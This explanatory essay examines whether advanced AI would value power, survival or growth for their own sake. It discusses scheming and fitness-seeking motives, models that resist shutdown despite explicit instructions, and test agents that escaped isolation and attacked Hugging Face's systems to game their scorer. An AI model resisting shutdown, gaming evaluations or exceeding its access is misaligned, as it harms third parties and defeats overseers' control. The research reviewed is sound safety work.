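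An invented game shows one way this could happen. Opening a chest is worth 10 and ends the game. The designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for every step the agent spends gathering keys, and the keys never run out. If the agent discounts the future by 2 per cent per step, gathering keys forever is worth 0.1/0.02, or 5, so it opens the chest. For a more patient agent that discounts by only 0.1 per cent, gathering forever is worth 0.1/0.001, or 100, so it never opens the chest, even though each bonus is only a hundredth of the prize.

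A designer could avoid this by rewarding only the first few keys. Rewarding something also doesn't guarantee that the agent will value it, since the agent in the maze learned to pursue keys without being rewarded for them. The case for shaping is weaker for a system like Agent-3 than for a beginner at Minecraft, because a language model can often complete part of a task on its first attempt, so its developers have something to reward from the start.

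### Motives that behave alike

Redwood Research, an organization that works on AI safety, has a more general way of thinking about which motives would survive training, called the behavioral selection model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* states its principle in terms of "cognitive patterns", the parts of an AI's thinking that drive what it does. A pattern is more likely to influence the AI's behaviour in deployment, when people are using the finished system, if it acts in ways that bring this about. Three kinds of motive fit the description especially well:

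- **Fitness-seekers** want influence in deployment as a final goal, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want the same influence as a means to long-term power, which they could use for almost any final goal.
- **Kludges** are patchworks of narrower final goals that together produce behaviour training selects, for example flattering the user or writing code that recognizes the test cases.

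Suppose a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge each write a program that passes its tests. The fitness-seeker wants to be selected, the schemer wants to be able to act later, and the kludge just wants to pass tests. Training that scores only the program can't favour one over the others.

Something other than their behaviour in training must therefore decide between them. In January 2026, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extended the older idea that an AI might seek reward. Reward-seeking is a natural guess because it is a simple goal and needs no reasoning about what the reward is for. The article argues that the same is true of other fitness-seekers, such as an agent that wants to be selected whether or not it gets a reward. A schemer needs extra reasoning to work out why doing well now will serve its plans later. On the other hand, there are very many long-term goals a schemer could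 have. Which consideration matters more depends on what kinds of goal and reasoning a network learns most easily, and nobody can yet predict that with much confidence.

Selection works against open-ended expansion if the expansion is visible and lowers the agent's score at all. Suppose one version of an agent hoards computing power, another takes only what it needs, and the ratio of the first to the second falls by 1 per cent in each round of training. After 1,000 rounds, the ratio will be about 1/23,000 of its starting value. Real training is less thorough because it adjusts one network instead of choosing among many. Kokotajlo notes that training may be unable to move a network from one set of goals to another, even if the new goals would score higher.

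A love of growth could still survive training if the agent never had a chance to act on it in a way that lowered its reward, or if the agent hid it. A schemer that wanted to fill the galaxy with machines for their own sake would behave in training like one that wanted paperclips. Selection therefore gives no reason to expect schemers to want expansion more often than other long-term goals.

Fitness-seekers are closer to the expander because their final goal concerns their own influence, but this goal needn't be open-ended. A fitness-seeker might be content to be the model its company uses, or it might want as much influence over the world as it could get. The two kinds would behave the same way in training if the only influence available there were selection for deployment. A kludge might like resources as one of its many narrow goals, as the agent in the maze seemed to like keys, and its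 other goals might or might not restrain this one.

### Characters from human text

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, instead predict an AI assistant's behavior from the character it has been trained to play. In their account, a language model has to represent what people believe and want in order to predict text by and about them, so it can write many different characters, as a novelist can. Later training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it.

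If this is right, a trained agent would probably have many values, most of them recognizably human, rather than a single goal that it pursued without limit. Marks and colleagues argue that when a network can already simulate goal-directed characters, training will adapt one of them more easily than it will develop new goals. Most of the later training also teaches the network to produce conversation and work that could plausibly come from a helpful, knowledgeable person.

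Their best evidence comes from training that has unintended effects. When researchers train a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it may also start expressing a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen if the requests ask for insecure code. The code is much the same in both cases, but writing it suggests malice only when nobody asked for it to be insecure.

This is another way useful behaviour could change an agent's final goals. If an agent earned rewards by hoarding computing power that its colleagues needed, training might make it greedier in general, and greedy people often want more than they can use. If it earned rewards by getting what a project needed and returning the rest, training might make it more responsible. Whether the agent came to want computing power for its own sake or only as a means would depend on what kind of person would acquire it the way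 the agent did.

An agent with human-like values could still want power or freedom for their own sake. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. They also point out that fiction seldom includes characters who are comfortable with being switched off or modified. An agent that learned its values from human text might therefore be more likely than Omohundro's chess robot to want autonomy as an end.

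Fictional AIs may also influence an agent's goals. When researchers began a Claude model's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a goal of making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it took this goal from stories about AI, because its later training is unlikely to have encouraged it. They want developers to add stories about well-behaved AIs to the training text. They cite a 2026 study in which more descriptions of good AI behaviour in that text led to better-behaved assistants, while more descriptions of bad behaviour had the opposite effect.

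The character might not be stable either. Emotional conversations can make some models drift away from it. Marks and colleagues also consider the possibility that a model is writing a story in which a genuinely helpful assistant later becomes corrupt. The Assistant would not be planning this, so studying its character would give no warning.

Kokotajlo agrees with much of this. In his account, Agent-3 also begins with the ability to play many roles and settles into that of a helpful assistant. He disagrees about what happens when the company then trains it on long tasks that require independent action. He expects this training to distort the role and turn some means into final goals. Its goals would then change more slowly and might become fixed.

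Marks and colleagues aren't sure that the Assistant role would survive. Neural networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games to imitate, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no human character behind it. They expect that far more training of this kind would make such behaviour more likely. Tasks unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly, might have the same effect. Developers greatly increased this kind of training during 2025. Marks and colleagues' impression, which they did not measure, is that the Assistant's character did not become a worse guide to behaviour.

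Marks and colleagues also describe how an AI assistant could pursue something that none of its characters wanted. If a company trains a model to keep users engaged, the model might develop a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character is holding the user's attention. Each character could be sincere and have no interest in engagement, while the system as a whole pursued it. A company that rewarded wider use of its product might get a system that sought growth in the same way. Marks and colleagues think such a simple mechanism might stop working in situations very different from training, so it would be a poor basis for expansion across a galaxy.

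## Current language models: what has been measured

Researchers have asked language models to choose between outcomes and have watched what models do when something gets in the way of their work. The models' choices showed some preference for power and for being copied, and several models have resisted shutdown. None of this yet shows that a model wants survival, power, autonomy or growth for their own sake.

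### Forced choices and fitted utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming chief technology officer of Google, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The model had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and put the options in both orders because a model with no preference often picks the same letter every time.

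They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for answers that change from one attempt to the next. The chance that the model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap in utility into a probability. Suppose that every variance is 0.5, and that the average utilities are 2 for saving a sick child, 1 for receiving $500,000 and 0 for receiving a kayak. The model would choose saving the child over the money about 84 per cent of the time, and over the kayak about 98 per cent of the time. If no set of averages and variances predicts a model's choices well, the model has no single consistent ranking.

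The fit improved steadily with the size of the model. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a circle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Large models also named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. But a consistent ranking doesn't show why a model ranks an outcome where it does, so it can't be used to distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one.

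### Power, copies and changed values

Mazeika and colleagues looked for power-seeking by scoring each outcome on how much power it would give an AI and comparing the scores with the fitted utilities. Most models had a moderate preference for power that doesn't depend on physical force, and this preference neither grew nor shrank with capability. More capable models generally ranked coercive power low, with a few exceptions.

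These correlations can't show whether a model values power as an end or as a means. A man who wants money only to feed his children will still rank $500,000 above $10. A model could also have learned the ranking from human writing, where wealth and high office are usually presented as desirable. To test whether a model values power for its own sake, researchers would have to offer it a choice between power it could never use and something small but useful.

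The researchers also described futures in which an AI reproduces. They scored each one by multiplying the benefit to reproduction by how closely the new AIs resembled the model. These scores again correlated moderately with the models' utilities, although the correlation exceeded 50 per cent for some models. This comes close to testing whether a model would accept a successor that served its other goals better. But a successor that closely resembles the model probably also shares its goals, so a model that cared only about those goals could also prefer such successors.

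Other questions tested what trade-offs models would make. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, placed more value on its own well-being than on that of a middle-class American, but it would give up some of its well-being for enough of someone else's. This doesn't settle whether it valued its well-being for its own sake, since agents also make trade-offs between things they value for their own sake. The curve that fitted these choices, a × ln(N) + b for a quantity N, has no upper limit. Each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility, so an agent that followed the curve at every quantity would always want more. But the researchers fitted it to a limited range of quantities, and to well-being and lives rather than power.

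Finally, they tested whether models disfavored changes to their own values. They took pairs of outcomes that a model ranked clearly and described a future in which its preference had reversed. Larger models tended to be more averse to futures that reversed their strongest preferences. Bostrom's argument for goal preservation predicts this aversion for almost any final goal, so the result is poor evidence that a model values its independence as an end. Mazeika and colleagues add that it doesn't show present models actively resisting such changes.

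One of their experiments deals directly with means and ends. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One start might lead to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other only 20 per cent. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, an agent that cares only about endings should value the starts at 0.7 and 0.2. The utilities of larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

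Larger models therefore seem to value some things roughly in proportion to the outcomes they lead to. If the models also valued these means slightly for their own sake, the test would have trouble detecting it, because the fit would be only slightly worse. Researchers could use the same design to study power, by describing a powerful position that makes every outcome worse and checking whether the model still prefers it.

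### Preferences that change with the task

Mazeika and colleagues checked their results by translating the questions, changing the spelling and labels, and placing the questions among software logs. They report results for two models, GPT-4o and its smaller version, and each model's rankings hardly changed. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that such checks don't vary the task the model is working on, which is what varies most in ordinary use.

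One study compared the choices five models made while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script with choices made without any such task. Across 50 outcomes, the categories stayed in roughly the same order, but rankings within a category often changed. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model that would give up ten units of one thing for one of another while working on a news article might give up about 25, or only four, while working on a school essay. Choices about self-preservation were among the more sensitive to the task.

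If a model's ranking of its own survival depends on what it is writing, part of that ranking probably comes from the writing task rather than from a lasting goal. A person who values her own life doesn't value it less while writing an essay. The video script is weaker evidence, because it requires the model to speak as the user, whose preferences may differ from its own.

Developers' own tests give similar results. Trhlik and colleagues cite a recent Anthropic system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model), which reports that the model's choices between pairs of options changed substantially depending on who asked and how. The test covered only one family of models and a narrow scenario about model welfare, and we can't use it to answer any of the four questions about final goals. But it suggests that a single welfare interview is a poor guide to what a model would protect.

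Capability may increase this sensitivity. In a related test on countries, the smallest of the five models, with 8 billion parameters, changed its rankings significantly in 15 of 60 comparisons between contexts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more consistent. The two results are compatible, because a capable model could be very consistent within one kind of task and also very good at adapting to another.

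*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers an explanation of the inconsistency that remains, which is that a single model has several rankings. Suppose a model answers as one of three characters, each equally often:

- **The survivor** ranks survival above money and money above freedom.
- **The merchant** ranks money above freedom and freedom above survival.
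- **The rebel** ranks freedom above survival and survival above money.

Each character's preferences are consistent, but the model as a whole chooses survival over money, money over freedom, and freedom over survival, each two thirds of the time, so its preferences are circular. Averaging the answers would hide a character that put survival first. Circular preferences were rare in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, so any separate rankings in those models must mostly have agreed, or one must have dominated.

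### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model try harder

As Bostrom points out, a system hardly has a goal unless the goal is connected to its decisions. A model might rank outcomes consistently when asked without the ranking affecting its other decisions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven recent models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first confirmed that a fitted ranking predicted choices, with an average accuracy of 94 per cent on pairs left out of the fitting.

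Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. These outcomes included some that the model ranked high and some that it ranked low. Three AI judges compared the texts without knowing about the promised funding. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work at all.

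| Version tested | Compared with | How often judges preferred the version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranked high | Prize it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" at the task | "Skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

The figure for preferred prizes does not differ significantly from chance, with a confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. The other results show that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect improvement, which rules out the simplest explanations for this finding.

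The study doesn't show whether a model would work harder to survive or gain power, because the prizes were policies or lives saved in particular countries, religions and animal species. It tests an assumption behind all four questions, that a stated preference affects conduct. But the result may only reflect training that taught the models to work equally well whatever outcome they prefer, as a good translator does even when she dislikes her client's favourite charity. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences did match the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused. A preference may therefore influence a model's decision about an outcome without affecting how hard the model works to bring it about.

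### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Models that can run commands on a computer can act on a preference as well as state one. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train them to solve problems without help. Omohundro's chess robot example suggests that a system which learns to get around obstacles may treat its own shutdown as one.

In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether language models resist being shut down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Each model worked through a series of simple problems. Partway through, it learned that going on to the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems.

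Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that sometimes interfered with the shutdown. Rates differed greatly between models and reached 97 per cent in one case, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Rates also depended on the instruction's wording and position. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where an operator puts standing instructions, than in the user's message. *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication by BlueDot, found resistance in about 15 per cent of runs with OpenAI's o4-mini. With 100 runs per condition, the true rate could be from about 9 to 23 per cent.

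In reply, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour to conflicting instructions. The model's written reasoning suggested that it treated finishing the problems as its main goal and misjudged the priority of the shutdown instruction. When the researchers told the model that allowing shutdown came first, it stopped resisting.

This is good evidence that Gemini was protecting the task and not itself, but it is weaker evidence about other models. Palisade's earlier post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's models without ending it. The DeepMind team doesn't claim that its clarification would work everywhere. A model could also have a general preference for staying on but allow shutdown when told to.

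Still, these results can be explained without assuming that the models value survival for its own sake. The models had unfinished work, which is reason enough to avoid shutdown, as it is for the robot fetching coffee. The tests therefore don't show whether a model would shut down once it had finished. It would be more informative to offer shutdown after the last problem, or to tell the model that another copy was ready to solve the remaining problems and see whether it allowed the shutdown.

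### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Someone who saw only that their access was spreading might have concluded that they wanted to expand.

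METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to investigate the attack with Redwood Research's chief scientist. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test scored its participants. Many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. On this account, the agents extended their reach because they thought it would help them pass.

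The investigators had an AI model label the reasons 100 agents gave when they joined the attack at its peak. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
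| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned them, had made mistakes elsewhere in the investigation and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack.

The 66 agents with a broader interest in access are harder to classify. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. This resembles Kokotajlo's intermediate case, in which an agent gathers means by rule of thumb. Whether the rule had become a goal depends on what the agents would have done with access that was plainly useless. One small piece of evidence comes from an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to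 its own task, and it seemed to lose interest when its helpers found no connection. The decline of the attack as a whole is harder to interpret, because most of the agents stopped running at about the same time, probably for reasons outside their control.

Some agents also took part in experiments that were likely to end their own runs, to get information for others. One still had a very large budget left, but reasoned that its chance of passing might already be close to zero. An agent that valued its continued operation above everything would not have agreed to this. These agents were often willing to give way to others that could carry on the work, though most had little to lose and some hesitated. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their willingness. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour,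 or what the agents would have done in other circumstances.

### From these models to a far more capable one

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that some leading systems today resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will also do so without substantial intervention, and that some future systems will do so even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The Palisade tests support the first claim, although the paper suggests that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. Inferring the third claim from the first requires an argument about how motives change with capability and with what is at stake, which a test built on simple problems can't provide.

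Extrapolating the trends doesn't show what a superintelligent agent would want either. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability mainly by scores on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and a superintelligence would be far more capable than even a perfect score could show. Larger models were more averse to coercive power, which is reassuring, but they were also more averse to changes in their values. A very capable agent with both traits might refuse to seize power by force and also refuse correction, or it might drop one of the traits when they conflicted.

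Current models have also rarely been tested in conditions that would show whether they want growth for its own sake. In almost every behavioural test, the model has an unfinished task, a limited budget and something it still needs, so it has ordinary reasons to seek more. A superintelligence might one day have far more than its other goals required, but that would be the first time researchers had observed an agent in that position.

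People who test an agent's goals might also be unable to trust what they see. The agents in July put great effort into making their work look legitimate to an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their records. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents meant to deceive people. But a more capable agent that expected people to judge its goals would have the same kind of reason to give the answers those people hoped for.

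## An agent that reconsiders its own final goals

In most of the cases so far, a designer, training or a random draw has set the agent's final goals. People sometimes change theirs, as when someone leaves a political cause after many years to devote herself to her family. If a superintelligence could change its final goals too, it might lose a desire for endless growth, or develop one after starting with modest goals.

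### Judging a new goal by the old one

The usual reason for doubting that an agent would change its final goal is that it has to judge any new goal by the one it already has. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a superintelligent paperclip maker that starts to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips, so it compares how many it would make by keeping its goal and by switching. If it expects a billion from keeping the goal and a thousand from switching, it keeps the goal. It could understand ecology and ethics better than any human and still reach this conclusion.

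By the same reasoning, an agent has a reason to keep any goal it already has. An expander would refuse an offer to make it content with one galaxy, because it would then grow less. The exceptions Bostrom lists, such as changing a goal to win others' trust, still apply.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine that intelligent couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal would never have been simply to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier to do. He later admitted that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The argument shows how an agent with a settled final goal would treat that goal, but not that every highly intelligent agent would have one.

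It also assumes that the agent can predict what its actions will do to it. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, points out that a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality itself, so even an agent that never meant to change its goal might do so by mistake. If the chance of such a mistake were one in a thousand each year, the agent would have about a 37 per cent chance of keeping its goal for a thousand years. It could lower the risk by checking its copies against one another, but a mistake that got past the checks could leave it with almost any goal.

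### Totschnig's fully autonomous agent

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks the case for goal preservation is mistaken. He uses "autonomy" in the stronger sense, which goes back to Kant, so a fully autonomous AI would choose its own final goals.

He admits that two obvious objections to goal preservation are inconclusive. The first is that humans change their deepest goals, but they may do so only because evolution left them with a jumble of drives, none of them truly final. The second is that refusing to reconsider a goal seems stupid, but it may seem so only to humans.

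Totschnig's own objection is that an agent's goals depend on its beliefs about the world. Those beliefs determine what it takes the goal to mean, which becomes a serious problem when science changes. They also determine whether it considers the goal valid. He argues that a superintelligence with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are and know that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it. It would therefore drop a goal its own values didn't support. Philosophers disagree about where values come from. Totschnig considers four answers (the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution and its own will) and expects the agent to change its original goal under all four.

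He calls this argument incontrovertible, but if every goal needs a value behind it, whatever the agent appeals to last functions as a final goal. Dennis describes an agent that makes paperclips in order to serve humanity and switches to another product once the world has enough of them. It changes its lower goals but still aims to serve humanity. An agent might also understand that nothing justifies making paperclips and want to make them anyway, as people keep up hobbies they would never try to justify. Totschnig accuses his opponents of modelling future AI on today's machines, but The Ethics Blog (2022) suggests that he in turn projects a human self-image onto it.

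Even if Totschnig is right, full autonomy is a capacity, which an agent can have without valuing it. Suppose an agent has reflected and given up paperclips for ecosystems. Someone then offers to protect twice as many ecosystems if the agent lets them make its new goal permanent. An agent that merely has the capacity to change its goals would accept, because the offer serves its new goal. It might refuse if it expected to learn more about what is worthwhile, but only to avoid being stuck with a mistake. An agent that valued choosing its own goals would want something in return for giving up that choice, even if it was sure it would never change its mind again. Totschnig's argument gives no reason to expect such an agent. The Kantian answer comes closest, since an agent that found its values in its own reason might come to value that reason, though it might then value reason wherever it occurred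 rather than its own freedom in particular.

### Learning a goal by making it coherent

Petersen, another philosopher, thinks an agent could improve its final goal without judging it by a further goal. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) starts from the difficulty of defining a paperclip. A full definition would have to settle whether a staple counts, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one that nobody is left to use. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the agent would have to work out some of the answers itself.

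Petersen argues that an agent can revise its final goals by adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together, treating none of them as fixed. This is a reply to the objection that any standard the agent used to correct its goal would have been its real goal all along, while a change made without a standard would be arbitrary. For example, if a goal both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres, some part of it has to change, and the agent doesn't need another goal to see this.

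Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics. He borrows Hortense, a character from the philosopher Sharon Street. Like the man in Parfit's example, she doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows that when the day comes she will care and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent would not plot against its later selves like this. Software that can copy and rewrite itself also has no sharp line between its later selves and separate successors, so the agent has to cooperate with its successors too.

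Petersen extends the same chain backwards. The agent should interpret its goal in light of what its designers wanted when they built it, which was presumably usable paperclips. The designers' goals are in turn connected to those of other people. The agent therefore ends up trying to make its goal fit with everyone's, and Petersen thinks this is more or less ethical reasoning. Such an agent would be very unlikely to have growth as a final goal unless people in general wanted growth for its own sake.

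The step backwards, from successors to designers, is the weakest part of the argument. A paperclip maker cares what its successors want because their goals affect how many paperclips get made. What its designers wanted makes no difference to that number, so it has no reason to care unless its goal is already to do what they meant. Coherence doesn't rule out terrible goals either. Petersen himself cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He also admits that the argument may fail for a goal simple enough to specify exactly, and he puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

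### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

A superintelligence might also change its goals because it discovered what is objectively right. Häggström lists three conditions for this, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and learning them must compel the agent to act on them.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* concentrates on the last requirement, which involves moral internalism. One form of this view holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of philosophers who study the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent did so for internalism. If these views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both, but Dung thinks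 realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Internalism might not make a superintelligence any safer even if it is true. Some people can discuss ethics expertly without caring about it at all. Strict internalists usually accept that such people exist, but say they are only using moral words, not making genuine moral judgements. On this view, a superintelligence could still call killing wrong and then kill everyone, but it would not have sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Weaker versions of internalism apply only to agents that meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal, and a machine might not meet it.

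Dung also considers the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations may be linked to learning to respond to evidence in general. If so, a system that responded badly to moral considerations might also respond badly to evidence. Dung replies that reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at earning almost any kind of reward, though he leaves open whether this is true of abilities as broad as a superintelligence's. His reply also treats the reward as the system's goal, but a system's goal can differ from what it was rewarded for. The agent in the maze game acquired the goal of collecting keys, although its developers had rewarded it only for opening chests.

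Objective morality might not discourage expansion. If it consisted of the Ten Commandments, an example Häggström uses, an agent that followed it might have no reason to leave Earth. If it required as much pleasure as possible, the agent would have reason to rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström recalls that Bostrom once proposed a compromise in which humanity would keep the Milky Way and give up the other hundred billion galaxies. A machine that carried this out would expand about as far as any paperclip maker, but only as a means of producing pleasure.

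### Whether intelligence includes questioning one's goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different criticism. People who warn about superintelligence usually claim that it would surpass humans in virtually every field and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think the first claim is about general intelligence, which in humans includes asking whether one's goals are good. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching a given goal. If both claims are true, but about different kinds of intelligence, the danger doesn't follow from them.

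Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a superintelligence from revising its goals. It might be unable to think about them, or able but unwilling. It might think about them and never change them, or change them and not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon find none of these explanations convincing, because humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Häggström is also unconvinced that a superintelligence would be unable to think about its goals or would fail to act on new ones. He is uncertain how often one would reflect on its goals, but expects it to keep them when it does, because it would judge them by the goals it already has.

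Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligence that wants only to win at Go. Those who warn about such a machine expect it to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, but never that killing everyone would be bad. Müller and Cannon think it arbitrary to allow the first thought and not the second. Häggström replies that the machine can consider whether killing everyone would be bad as easily as anyone can, but that it need not conclude that it would be, since greater intelligence also makes an agent less likely to believe false claims. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false. If "bad" means something else, such as reducing the balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine can agree that killing everyone would be bad and not care.

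Häggström's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but only for a machine with a clear and fixed final goal. He suggests that humans are more flexible because they are confused about what they want. Training might leave an AI confused in the same way. An agent whose preferences shifted with its task, as those of current language models do, would have conflicts to resolve, and reflection could change how it behaved. Dung replies that the human equivalent of a final goal may be a basic drive, such as the need for food or air, which people don't revise however much they reflect. But people sometimes starve themselves for a cause, so they can override even a basic drive.

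### When a goal stops making sense

Even an agent determined to keep its goal may have to change it if the goal depends on a mistaken ontology, or view of what kinds of things exist. Totschnig asks what people today would do with an old instruction phrased in terms of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought was released by burning. They could take it literally and give up, or guess what its writers would have wanted had they known modern chemistry. More precise terms don't fully solve this problem. The metre, for example, is defined as the distance light travels through a vacuum in a fraction of a second, so its definition depends on theories that could turn out to be wrong.

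A desire for growth can break down in the same way. Suppose that engineers who know only Newton's physics build an expander to have as many machines as possible at one moment, the start of year 1000 on its calendar. It has a home star and a colony 100 light years away, with synchronized clocks, and must choose between two plans for the colony. The steady plan gives the colony 1,000 machines throughout. The doubling plan gives it 100 machines at the start of year 1000, and the number doubles every ten years. The home star has the same number of machines under both plans, so the steady plan seems better by 900 machines.

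The expander then discovers special relativity. Observers moving relative to one another disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. For a ship that passes the home star at the start of year 1000, heading for the colony at half the speed of light, it is year 1050 at the colony, and the doubling plan has produced 3,200 machines. For a ship that passes at the same moment in the opposite direction at the same speed, it is year 950 there, and the plan has produced about three.

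| What the agent counts at the colony | Steady plan | Doubling plan |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in year 1000, as reckoned at home | 1,000 | 100 |
| Machines at that moment, for the ship heading there | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| Machines at that moment, for the ship heading away | 1,000 | about 3 |
| Years of existence of all machines, from 950 to 1050 | 100,000 | about 46,000 |

Neither ship's count is wrong, so the question of how many machines exist "now" has no single answer. The expander could keep using the home calendar, though it would know the choice was arbitrary. It could use each ship's own calendar, but then copies of the expander on different ships would disagree about which plan was better. Or it could add up how long each machine lasts by its own clock, as in the last row. All observers would agree on that total, but an agent that maximized it might prefer a few durable machines to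 many short-lived ones, which isn't quite the same as wanting growth.

The argument for goal preservation doesn't determine which of these repairs the expander would choose. It assumes the expander can judge each new goal by how much adopting it would achieve by the standard of the old one, but the old goal no longer ranks the options clearly.

This would hardly matter if no ship ever went faster than a thousandth of the speed of light, because observers would then disagree about the time at the colony by only about five weeks, and the first two repairs would almost always favour the same plan. Bostrom hopes designers could build an AI that keeps essentially the same final goal while coming to understand that goal better, but he says nobody knows how. Totschnig considers this hope misplaced, because nobody can predict how a superintelligence will come to see the world.

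### The obliqueness thesis

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has a more general account of how intelligence and goals affect each other, which she calls the obliqueness thesis. She argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same, and that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that intelligence leaves alone. She therefore rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which the only difficulty an agent faces is achieving its goal, and what she calls the diagonality thesis, on which final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

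One of her arguments is about bounded rationality, the reasoning of agents with limited computing power. Weak agents are likely to have inconsistent preferences, while stronger ones come closer to having a utility function because, as Omohundro argued, inconsistency wastes resources. So low intelligence is awkward to combine with perfectly consistent values, as is high intelligence with very inconsistent ones.

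Taylor models such an agent with logical induction, an algorithm that estimates how likely mathematical statements are to be true by running a betting market among a growing number of programs. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and it is hard to know in advance which ones these are. The market can settle on any of a wide range of probabilities for them, much as two agents might settle on different values, but its estimates still become more consistent with one another over time. If values behave like these estimates, they change as an agent thinks, but different agents need not end up with the same ones.

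Another argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices. Suppose one agent thinks two possible worlds are equally likely and cares equally about both. A second agent thinks the first world is twice as likely as the second, but cares half as much about what happens in it. If a plan achieves x in the first world and y in the second, the two agents value it at:

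- **First agent:** (1/2)x + (1/2)y
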